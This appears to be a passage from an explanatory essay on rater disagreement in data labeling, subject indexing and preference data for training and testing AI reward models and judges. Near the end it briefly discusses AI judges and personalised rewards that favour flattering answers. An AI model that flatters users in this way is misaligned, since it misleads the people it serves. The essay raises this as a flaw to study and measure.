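Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, argue that raters should agree completely on any dataset meant to serve as ground truth. They take disagreement as a sign that researchers designed or described the task badly, unless the researchers set out to collect different views. In one of their examples, raters had to say whether "missiles explode" applies to some, most or all missiles, and they gave all three answers. Some were probably thinking of missiles that do explode, and others of missiles that are able to explode. One more sentence in the instructions would have told them which was meant.

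In Oortwijn and colleagues' procedure, researchers settle the research question, write the task and guidelines, and check that all raters understand the key concepts in the same way before labeling begins. The raters then work independently, compare their labels and look for the source of each conflict. If the guidelines were unclear, the researchers rewrite them. After a large change, raters may have to redo even the labels they had agreed on, because they could have agreed by accident while reading the task differently. Oortwijn and colleagues oppose dropping the disputed items, since a system trained on the rest would have no guidance for the hard cases.

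This procedure would help with the diabetes answers. The two raters would soon discover that one had imagined a reader who wants to understand the disease and the other a reader who has to cook tonight. But their discussion wouldn't show which reader matters more, so the developer would have to decide, and from then on the labels would record that decision. One rater might also give way to the other, as may have happened in the summary experiment.

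*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from seven conferences and concluded that disagreement is a valuable signal that developers wrongly treat as noise. It also describes pressures that raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Raters who depend on the income may give the answer they think the client wants, and people who check a machine's suggestions tend to confirm them.

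The review doesn't show how often disagreement is informative, because it identifies themes in the papers and doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is error. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and a word stem for "perspectivism", which critics of a single ground truth are more likely to use. When the reviewers disagreed about whether to include a paper, they discussed it until they agreed. That was sensible, because they had written criteria and each paper had to be either in or out.

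### Letting the purpose decide

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that whether to seek agreement depends on what the labels are for. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a view set out in written guidelines. A researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think the worst datasets come from people who never chose between the two, because the labels then reflect neither a clear range of opinion nor a consistent rule.

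They illustrated the difference by having three groups of 20 raters label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group received different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

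The table uses a version of kappa for groups of raters. Kappa is low in the first two rows because one label was much more common than the other, so raters would have agreed about two thirds of the time by chance.

The middle row matters most for preference labels. The short definition did not raise agreement, and raters who were given it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave a personal view, apparently because they fell back on their own opinions. A developer who asks for "the more helpful answer" and adds a sentence of explanation may therefore be collecting raters' personal opinions without knowing it.

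The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can make people apply one standard, but it didn't test whether the standard was a good one. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the standard down, since outsiders can then read it and object. But guidelines are laborious to write and always leave gaps. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages, according to a whistleblower in 2021.

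Descriptive labels have different drawbacks. Researchers may need dozens or hundreds of raters to represent a population's views on a single item, and one study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 raters but only 15 items. Researchers also can't use agreement to check quality, because a rater who differs from the others may sincerely disagree or may have misread the post.

Some well-known feedback projects fall between the two kinds. Bai and colleagues largely let raters decide what "helpful" meant, as in a survey, but then trained a single reward model on the pooled answers, as if everyone had applied one standard. Indexing inside one agency is mostly prescriptive, which may partly explain why its indexers agree more with each other than with those of another agency.

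Even with prescriptive labels, raters seldom record which guideline they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out this problem and proposes storing the guideline with the label. An indexer who left *nutrition education* off the garden report could then cite the rule that a topic must fill 20% of the work. A colleague who included the term could cite a different rule or none, and their supervisor would know whether to correct one of the indexers or change the policy.

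### Keeping several names for the same thing

Indexers can also accept that people use different words and index each item under all of them. Patrick Durusau's blog quotes a 1983 finding by Furnas and colleagues that when two randomly chosen people name the same thing, their words match in only 10% to 20% of cases. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), by the same group, covers the words people spontaneously choose in five areas of computer use. In the passage Durusau reproduces, Furnas and colleagues conclude that no single word, however well chosen, will match more than a small share of people's attempts. In their simulations and experiments, long lists of alternative names, or indexes that weight each name by probability, made people three to five times as successful.

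An invented example shows how improvements of this size can arise. Suppose 30% of people use one word for an object, and 10% use each of seven other words. Two people then choose the same word 16% of the time, so an index with one person's word serves 16% of searchers on average. If every contributor must use the most common word, they agree perfectly and the index serves 30% of searchers. If five people each add their own word, they seldom agree, but the index serves 54% on average.

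The drawback of the longer list is that a search for a loosely related word will also bring up the document. Maron, Kuhns and Ray (1959), in *Probabilistic Indexing*, had already proposed a way to limit this. They objected that an indexer had to mark each term as applying to a document or not, though terms usually apply by degree and words mean somewhat different things to different people. They compared the indexer to a noisy telephone line. The search system receives the index terms and has to infer from them which documents the reader probably wants.

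In their method, each term carries a weight, which stands for the probability that a reader who wanted the document would ask for it with that term. The system combines the weight with information about how often readers use the document:

relevance number ∝ probability that a reader wants the document × weight of the term

Suppose readers want the garden report twice as often as a report on grain stores. They search for *food security* 30% of the time when they want the garden report and 90% of the time when they want the grain report. For that search, the garden report scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the grain report scores 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the reader sees the grain report first and the garden report below it. In an ordinary catalogue, the garden report would appear only if the second of its two indexers, who chose *food security*, had handled it.

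Maron and colleagues still called the variation noise, and they needed a guide to help people assign the weights. The weight describes readers' requests, not the share of indexers who chose a term. If all the indexers misjudge what readers will ask for, averaging their choices will give the wrong weight.

A catalogue can keep every name for a subject because a searcher uses one and ignores the rest. A chatbot has to write one reply, so it can't include every rater's preference in that way. It can come close, for example by giving the daughter three changes for this week and offering the full page on food groups if she wants it. Sorensen and colleagues proposed models that give several reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular perspective, and models whose answers match how opinion divides in a population. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model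 Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes these proposals as still largely theoretical.

### Reducing several labels to one

Most developers train on some combination of labels, and the simplest is a majority vote. It is suitable when the minority made mistakes, or when the developer has decided that the larger group should prevail. It requires several labels per item but no information about who gave them. When raters hold different defensible views, a majority vote hides the smaller group's view and makes a narrow majority look the same as full agreement.

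In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, the third of the three answers won for only 14 of 107 prompts, yet most raters accepted it for 73. If a developer records only the winner, nobody can tell from the data whether a losing answer was bad or just less popular.

Adjudication replaces the vote with a decision by an expert, or by the raters after discussion. It assumes there is a correct answer that reasoning can find, so it requires guidelines or expertise, and a lot of time. It works well for the chatbot answer with the invented source, because an expert can check whether the source exists. For the two diabetes answers, an expert could confirm that both are accurate, but would then choose between them on taste, as anyone else would.

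Developers can train on the proportion of raters who chose each label instead of picking a single label. If two of three raters call a post hateful, the program learns a target of 67% instead of 100%. The usual reward model already does something similar when it learns from every rater's label. The method assumes that the raters are a fair sample of the people whose views matter. It also needs enough raters, since three can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 and 100%. The proportions don't show who disagreed or why.

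### A test on hateful and offensive posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared some of these methods on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed about nearly half the posts in the training set. In the test set, they disagreed about 950 posts, and for 405 of those they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

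One program learnt from majority votes and another from proportions. A third learnt to predict 106 individual raters separately, then averaged its predictions.

| Training method | Accuracy when raters agreed | Accuracy when raters disagreed | Average confidence when wrong about "hateful or offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
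| Individual raters | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

All three methods did much worse on disputed posts. Modelling individual raters made the program less overconfident but also less accurate, and its accuracy on disputed posts labelled "offensive" fell to 24.5%. The study concludes that no later processing can repair the labels and that developers need to change how they collect them.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it accepts only one label per post, even when raters split two to one, and counts a prediction that matches the third rater as a mistake. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a certain kind of post offensive and 40% would call it hateful. When three raters split two to one on such posts, the majority says "offensive" only 60% of the time. A program that knew these shares and always gave the more common answer would therefore score 60% on the disputed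 posts, close to what these programs achieved. Much of the drop may come from labels that could change if different raters were chosen.

The study is more cautious about the cause of the disagreement. It says that with three raters per post, nobody can separate real differences in judgment from noise, since one person who misreads a post produces the same two-to-one split as one who sincerely disagrees. HateXplain offers a further clue because its raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. Pairs of raters who disagreed about "hateful or offensive" highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for pairs who agreed. Some highlighted identical words but chose different labels.

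This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of the disputes. The raters may have had different values, or they may only have had different definitions of "hateful" in mind. Detailed guidelines removed most of the second kind of disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving the raters a precise definition and seeing who still disagreed.

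The study recommends replacing the labels with a 1-to-5 harm scale, and predicts that raters will then disagree less at the boundary. Whether they do may depend on how researchers count disagreement. Raters using Ali and colleagues' five-point scales differed on about 85% of items, though perhaps often by only one point.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer state openly whose labels should decide. To filter toxic comments, a developer describes a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of political views. The program is trained to predict how each rater in the dataset would score a comment. It picks twelve raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them. Then it repeats this with other juries that fit the description and reports the median result.

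The method assumes that raters disagree because of who they are, and that a developer can say which raters are relevant to a decision. For the diabetes answers, a jury might consist of people who have the disease or cook for someone who does. The method also requires a record of which rater gave each label and of each rater's background. Gordon and colleagues had labels from 17,280 raters, each of whom had scored at least 20 comments.

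Raters' demographic backgrounds predicted their scores only roughly. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard program's prediction of an individual's score was off by 0.90 on average. Adding the rater's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity, which let the program learn from that person's earlier scores, reduced it to 0.61. A developer who chooses raters by demographic group alone would miss most of the differences between them.

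When 16 online moderators designed their own juries, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from a standard program's. The changes were concentrated among the more divisive comments. Some may have come from the new prediction method rather than the choice of jurors, because the standard program differed in both. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that a changed verdict is fairer. A developer can leave out the people a comment attacks, or choose racist jurors and get a racist program, and a company may use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. Storing raters' backgrounds also puts their privacy at risk.

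Gordon and colleagues tested only toxic comments. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to training language models, but its algorithm finds the groups of raters itself. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It retrains each reward model on its assigned raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group's reward is currently lowest.

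Training a language model for the worst-off group protects small groups whose preferences a pooled reward model would predict poorly. In a test with two groups of simulated raters, a single reward model predicted both groups' preferences fairly well when the groups were the same size, with 70% accuracy for the second. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than a coin toss. A language model trained for the worst-off group beat the original model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's, compared with 55% and 45% after ordinary training on the ten-to-one labels.

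The test was easy for a method of finding groups, because GPT-4 simulated the raters, the two groups had sharply different instructions, and Chakraborty and colleagues specified the number of groups. Real raters differ by degrees and contradict themselves, so they may not divide as neatly.

The labels also don't determine which group is worst off, because they fix only the gaps between rewards within each group. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards could make another group the worst off without contradicting any label. The developer therefore needs a rule from outside the labels to put the groups on a common scale.

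Suppose the developer has solved this and knows that 60% of users value the long diabetes answer at 1 and the short one at 0.4, while the other 40% value them at 0.2 and 0.8. The long answer has the higher average, 0.68 against 0.56. But a developer who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible would give the long answer a third of the time and the short one otherwise, so that each group gets an average of 0.6. This result doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so it would be the same if the second group made up 1% of users. It would also be the same if that group had misunderstood the question. *MPO* (2025), which describes another way to combine preferences, says that the method also has notable practical limitations.

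A developer can go further and learn a separate reward for every user. This removes the need for groups, and Gordon and colleagues' results suggest that a person's own history is more informative than their background. But it requires several labels from each user, and a new user has none. It also assumes that people's choices are stable and serve them well. Some PRISM participants scored the same reply very differently on different occasions. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattery that made them less willing to repair a quarrel, and a personal reward would capture that preference especially well.

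### How the choice changes a trained model

Ali and colleagues compared several of these choices in training. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to prompts related to gender, with about three raters per reply. They trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. The table shows how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

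| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including diverse views makes models safer.

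A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well, namely that the benefit comes from knowing how toxic people found a reply overall, which a majority vote partly discards, rather than from preserving disagreement. Averaging leaves one number per reply and hides disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The five methods also provided different amounts of training data. There were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 replies, and raters agreed fully on only about 260 of those replies, which could by itself explain why training on unanimous replies achieved so little.

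A coarser rating scale discards information in a similar way. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two points and left out neutral ratings, the improvement shrank from 0.242 to 0.198.

The choice of raters also mattered, though less than the method of combining their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic replies than models trained on men's (a difference of 0.035). Models produced more emotionally aware replies when trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants (0.049), and from White rather than Black participants (0.046). Raters within each group still disagreed a great deal, so a model trained on one group's ratings doesn't reflect the views of everyone in that group.

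All these comparisons count lower toxicity as better, with toxicity judged by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment can therefore show which labels bring a model closest to one fixed standard, but not which method best represents people who reject that standard.

### Errors and harmful demands

The strongest reason to make raters agree is that some of their differences shouldn't be kept. A rater who prefers a confident answer with an invented source has made a mistake, and a developer who trains on that label to preserve diversity will get a less truthful model. Other raters may knowingly want something harmful, such as insults aimed at a minority. Methods that protect small groups are the most exposed to both problems, because they have no way to separate neglected groups from mistaken or malicious ones.

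One reply is that recording a label doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Developers who store each rater's choice and reasons can still take a majority vote, correct errors or exclude a demand later, but they can't recover the other choices if they store only the winner. This is a good argument for keeping individual labels wherever raters have consented and the privacy risk is small. Developers still have to decide how to train the model, because it will behave in some way whichever labels they keep.

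Developers could also settle the facts and a few firm limits prescriptively, with guidelines and expert checks, and collect people's own preferences only among the answers that pass. An answer telling the daughter that her father could stop his medication would fail no matter how many raters liked it, while the long and short answers would both pass. This is compatible with Chua and colleagues' argument, since they don't claim that every losing answer is valid.

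The hard part is deciding where to put the limits. The HateXplain raters disagreed most about such a limit, and Munir and colleagues fear that companies will present the norms of a few Western countries as universal. Written limits at least let outsiders see what the company decided and argue with it. When the limits allow several good answers, the developer may not need to choose one for everyone. A chatbot, unlike a cataloguer, can ask the daughter whether she wants the full explanation or a plan for this week.

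## How should models be tested when there is no single right label?

Developers usually test an indexing program by comparing its terms with those a professional has already assigned to the same documents. Toepfer and Seifert (2018) report in *Content-Based Quality Estimation for Automatic Subject Indexing of Short Texts* that evaluators often use a single person's terms as the answer key, because it costs too much to have people judge the program's output. If that person left out a good term and the program supplies it, the comparison counts the term as an error.

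### One indexer as the answer key

Suppose the aid agency tests a program on its garden report, with the first indexer's four terms as the key, and the program happens to produce the second indexer's four terms. Only *domestic gardens* matches. It is one of four terms in each list, so the program's precision and recall are both 25%. Evaluators often combine the two into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

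This is also 25%, because F1 always equals Rolling's measure of agreement between two lists. The test measures how far the program agrees with one indexer and counts every disagreement as the program's mistake. A human indexer would lose marks in the same way. In the PsycINFO study, an indexer scored against a colleague's list would have had an average F1 of about 63%.

In *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026) give examples of terms that such a test counts as errors. They trained language models to reproduce the printed indexes of two works by Voltaire, page by page, and the best model reached an F1 of 0.67. A Voltaire specialist then reviewed a random sample of the output. For a page about bees, the indexer had chosen *bees* and *anthropomorphism*. The model added *experimental science*, which fits because Voltaire discusses a contemporary's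 twenty years of close observation. For a page that contrasts French poverty with the wealth of Italian trading cities, the indexer had chosen only *courage*, and the model added *Italy* and *luxury*.

Other errors were real. The model gave *gallantry* to a page about Alexander the Great, apparently because Voltaire mentions a magazine called the *Mercure galant*. Scoring against the key penalises *gallantry* and *experimental science* equally.

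Arana-Catania and colleagues argue that their scores are lower bounds on the model's quality, though they haven't measured how much the scores understate it. Their argument is plausible but not certain, because a model can also score higher by copying an indexer's bad habits.

### Are human ratings a ceiling?

Evaluators can avoid some of these false errors by asking professionals to judge the terms directly. Pouliquen, Steinberger and Ignat did this in *Automatic Annotation of Multilingual Text Collections with a Conceptual Thesaurus* for a program that assigns terms from Eurovoc, a thesaurus of about 6,000 terms that the European Parliament uses. One professional judged terms for 162 English texts and another for 98 Spanish texts. Both saw the program's terms and those of earlier indexers without knowing which were which.

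When the program gave six terms per Spanish text, about 46% matched the earlier indexers' terms. The Spanish professional accepted 82% of its top five terms and 75% of its top eight. The 46% comes from a larger set of texts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the terms that didn't match were acceptable. Ratings can overstate accuracy, though, because people may accept a term on a list that they would never have chosen themselves.

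The professionals didn't accept all the earlier indexers' terms either. They rated 74% of them good in English and 84% in Spanish. They rated another 4% in English and 3% in Spanish nearly right, meaning a broader or narrower term would have been better. The table counts these as accepted. Pouliquen and colleagues treated the human results as the most a program could achieve.

| Terms accepted | English | Spanish |
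|---|---|---|
| Earlier indexers' terms | 78% | 87% |
| Program's top term | 94% | 88% |
| Program's top three | 83% | 86% |
| Program's top five | 75% | 82% |
| Program's top eight | 67% | 75% |

The program's top term beat the supposed maximum in both languages, but this doesn't mean that the program indexed better than people. People assigned between five and six terms per text on average, and professionals might have accepted the earlier indexers' first choices just as often. It is fairer to compare five terms, where the program was 3 points behind the earlier indexers in English and 5 points behind in Spanish. Pouliquen and colleagues compared the human terms with the program's top eight in English and top eleven in Spanish, which made the program look worse.

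The human figure measures how often one professional accepted other people's terms. Even for lists of equal length, a program could beat it by choosing terms that nearly every professional would accept. The figure also depends on the judge. The Spanish professional found 11.6 terms per text appropriate on average and the English one only 8.2, so the higher figure for Spanish may partly reflect a more generous judge.

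### When the key and the experts pick different winners

Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, tested indexing methods at the German National Library in two ways. They compared the output with terms that the library's experts had assigned under German cataloguing rules. For six methods, experts also graded the top five suggestions from 0 (false) to 3 (very useful). A term was "useful" if it would make a good search query for the book. The table shows the results when the methods had only a book's title as input.

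| Method | F1 against the key | F1 from expert grades |
|---|---|---|
| XR-Transformer | 0.467 | 0.530 |
| Omikuji | 0.417 | 0.499 |
| LLM-Ensemble | 0.382 | 0.576 |
| ZestXML | 0.379 | 0.459 |
| AttentionXML | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Embedding-based matching | 0.285 | 0.433 |

The experts' grades give partial credit, so the columns can be compared only by how they rank the methods. XR-Transformer, which was trained on about 950,000 titles the library had already indexed, scored highest against the key. LLM-Ensemble, which gives several language models a few examples and converts their suggestions into library terms, got the highest grades from the experts. When the methods were given the first 30,000 characters of each book, LLM-Ensemble again had the highest expert grades and XR-Transformer again had the best F1 against the key.

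One likely reason is that a method scores well against the key by assigning terms as the library's cataloguers usually do, but earns good grades by choosing terms that would help a searcher. But the tests also differed in other ways, such as the number of terms counted. F1 against the key uses whatever number suits each method best, while the experts always graded five terms.

The experts graded each method on a different sample of 500 to 600 documents, so one method may have had easier documents. The reported 95% intervals for the two leading methods don't overlap (0.570 to 0.583 and 0.520 to 0.545), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the samples were comparable. Grading all the methods on the same documents would have been a stronger test.

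LLM-Ensemble's lead also depends on how much credit mediocre terms get. It produced only slightly more "very useful" terms than the other methods, but many more "useful" and "slightly useful" ones. A library that wanted only "very useful" terms might see little difference between the methods.

D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 5*, report a similar reversal in LLMs4Subjects, a competition to index records from the German library TIB. When systems were scored against the answer key for the full collection, Annif came first and the DNB-AI-Project fourth. Librarians then judged up to 20 suggestions per system for 122 records, and the DNB-AI-Project came first and Annif fourth. Recall in the librarians' evaluation took account of correct terms that the key had missed.

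The two rankings differ less than the reversal suggests. The ranking against the key averaged recall over lists of 5 to 50 terms, while the librarians' ranking went only up to 20. With five terms, Annif and the DNB-AI-Project scored almost the same against the key, at 49% and 47%. The same four systems took the top four places in both rankings. The key separated strong systems from weak ones but ranked the best ones less reliably, much as relevance judgments do for search systems.

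LLM-Ensemble is also a version of the DNB-AI-Project's system, by the same team, so the two tests aren't independent evidence that experts prefer terms from language models in general.

### Building a better key

Golub and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't depend on one indexer's memory. The evaluator chooses three subject areas and 20 documents in each. Two professional indexers, two subject experts and two ordinary users assign terms to every document. The evaluator merges their terms with those from every system under test into one list. Two senior indexers, and preferably two users, then remove the wrong terms and add any that everyone missed.

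They also describe a less laborious alternative, which is to keep the existing key and have someone judge only the terms on which the key and the program differ. The garden report has six such terms. All six would probably pass, which would raise the program's precision from 25% to 100%. This method normally counts shared terms as correct, so it won't catch a mistake that both the indexer and the program made.

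Golub and colleagues admit that asking experts for a consensus means assuming that every document has one best set of terms for all purposes and users. "This is clearly not the case," they write, but they leave the problem aside. A panel thinking only of nutritionists might delete *development projects* from the garden report's list. An evaluator could reduce this problem by recording which groups of users each term would help and scoring the system separately for each group.

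People also disagree when they rate labels directly. In an earlier test that Golub and colleagues describe, people rated the subject classes that a program had assigned to web pages. Despite detailed instructions, for some pages different people rated the same class correct, partly correct and incorrect.

The procedure therefore also tests whether the terms help people find documents. The evaluator indexes about 10,000 documents with each method, and users search for both assigned topics and their own. The system retrieves documents using the combined terms from all the methods, and the users grade the results. The evaluator then works out which of those documents each method would have found alone, and examines the failures. This comes closer to answering Cooper's objection, because a method gets credit for helping searchers rather than for resembling another indexer. It also takes much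 more work, and Golub and colleagues say that their recommendations rest on their best intuition.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Tests of reward models often use the same kind of answer key. *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for them, pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and a reward model is right if it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Another benchmark, PPE, uses 16,000 pairs that people labelled on Chatbot Arena and has a separate part that tests correctness, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

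As with the disputed HateXplain posts, a reward model that predicts exactly how people split will still often be marked wrong if the benchmark stores one person's choice. If the benchmark stores the majority's choice instead, a perfect score is possible, but a reward model that scores the short diabetes answer higher is simply marked wrong.

Reward models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, across 17 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 with three benchmarks that measure accuracy, and 0.89 with PPE's human preferences. But these correlations don't show that any of the benchmarks predicts how a trained chatbot will behave.

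*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they worked when used to choose the best of several answers and to train language models. It then compared these rankings with those from three benchmarks of personal preferences, including its own. Its own benchmark agreed most closely, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for choosing answers and 0.37 for training. The correlations for the other two benchmarks ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

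All these values are multiples of 1/35, which fits a ranking of only six reward models. A random ordering of six models would score 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the new benchmark scored above 0.9 and the others about 0.7. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that scores on PPE and *RewardBench 2* are more strongly linked to later performance, so the evidence is mixed, and developers would do well to check the link for their own task.

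### What does matching human agreement prove?

Some projects define correctness as agreement. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a huge collection of labelled web pages for training language models, counts labels as correct if annotators, human or model, agree on them far more often than chance would predict. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, criticise this reliance on agreement in educational AI and want labels that reflect their impact.

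Developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. This is good evidence that the judge isn't answering at random, but as with Eurovoc, the rate of human agreement doesn't by itself set a ceiling on the judge's score. In both of the hypothetical projects described earlier, two raters agree 73% of the time. In the first, raters split 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, so a judge that always picked the majority's answer would agree with a random rater 84% of the time, 11 points more than another rater would. In the second, raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, so even the best possible judge would agree with a random rater only 73% of the time.

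Matching human agreement also doesn't show that a judge makes the same mistakes as people. In the project with the 84 to 16 splits, a judge that agreed with raters 73% of the time would choose the less popular answer on about 16% of pairs. A typical rater does this too, but if different raters do it on different pairs, a majority vote removes most of the effect. If the judge does it whenever the less popular answer is flattering, running it again won't correct the error. If most raters also prefer flattery, the judge can match the majority on every pair and share their error.

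*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared three people with 13 language models on tasks from 14 political science studies. The people and models applied the same written rules to 100 texts per study. The table reports agreement as alpha, which corrects for chance, and leaves out the oldest model, which did much worse.

| Tasks | People with one another | Models with people |
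|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models also had trouble with the same texts as people. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched a third person about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed. After the researchers wrote clearer rules for one task, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. It may have helped that the same three people were recoding texts they had already seen, but most of the recent models also agreed more with people under the new rules.

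Nakamura and colleagues conclude that agreement gives researchers little reason to prefer careful human coding to recent models. Their results support the view that ambiguous texts and rules cause much of the disagreement. But the three human coders were the researchers themselves, who had no training or practice on the tasks, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more often.

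The form of the question matters too, since a forced choice can make raters and AI judges with the same view seem to disagree. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced choices with asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. If an AI judge picks "toxic" whenever it is unsure and raters pick "not toxic" when they are unsure, the judge's score will understate how well it agrees with them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices can't show how many of them found both answers reasonable, unless the form has an option for saying so. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

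They also tested five language models as judges of toxic comments, and found that the usual check could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the best one. The data contained only forced choices, so this figure assumes that 30% of the raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Under that assumption, the selected judge made the same decisions as raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best judge. If the share was 20% or less, the usual check selected the best judge. The study shows that the problem can be serious, but not how often it occurs.

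### One test item from start to finish

A developer could combine these methods to test a chatbot's advice. The procedure below is an inference from the studies of indexing, search and feedback. None of those studies tested the whole procedure, and the numbers are invented.

The item is the daughter's question about her father's diabetes, with three possible answers. Two are the long and short answers from before. The third is brief and friendly, and says he can stop taking his tablets once he eats well. Ten raters each choose the best answer, mark every answer as acceptable or not, and give a one-sentence reason. Five choose the long answer because it is complete, three choose the short one because she could use it tonight, and two choose the third because it is reassuring.

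A few weeks later, the developer shows the raters the answers again in a different order. Nine repeat their choice. One switches from the long answer to the short one and explains that both are fine. This rater has no strong preference, so the developer shouldn't count the first choice as a vote against the short answer.

A dietitian and a doctor then review the split. They find the long and short answers accurate and reject the third as dangerous. The two raters who chose the third hadn't thought about the tablets and withdraw their choice when the doctor explains the risk, so those two labels were noise. The other raters' reasons show that they disagreed about what the daughter needs, which her message doesn't say. The developer could add to the message that she is cooking tonight and ask the raters again, but real users often leave out such details. The key therefore lists both accurate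 answers as acceptable, with a note of whom each would suit, and lists the third as unacceptable.

This changes which reward models score well. Suppose the old key used the original votes to rank the long answer first, the short one second and the dangerous one last. One reward model ranks the short answer first, the long one second and the dangerous one last. Another ranks the long answer first, the dangerous one second and the short one last.

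| Reward model's ranking | Pairs right under the old key | Pairs right under the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Short, long, dangerous | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Long, dangerous, short | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

Unlike the old key, the new key can distinguish a difference in taste from a preference for dangerous advice over safe advice, because it doesn't score the order of the two acceptable answers.

Finally, the developer checks what happens to people who use the advice. Volunteers with a similar question receive either the long or the short answer at random, and a week later a researcher asks what they understood and what they changed. If the short answer leads to better meals and the long one to better understanding, both belong in the answer key. If people can't remember or use anything from the long answer, the developer should reconsider it, no matter how many raters liked it. These checks are too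 slow and expensive for every item, but the developer could run them on a sample, starting with the questions where a bad answer would do the most harm.

An answer key that accepts more answers is also easier to satisfy, so it may not separate two good chatbots. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some labels remain ambiguous, which also works here. Suppose chatbot A gives the better answer on 45 of 100 questions, chatbot B on 35, and reviewers find both equally acceptable on the other 20. A wins between 45% and 65% of the time, depending on how those 20 are decided. The developer can report that range and the number of unacceptable answers each chatbot gave, instead of making raters choose a winner on all 100.
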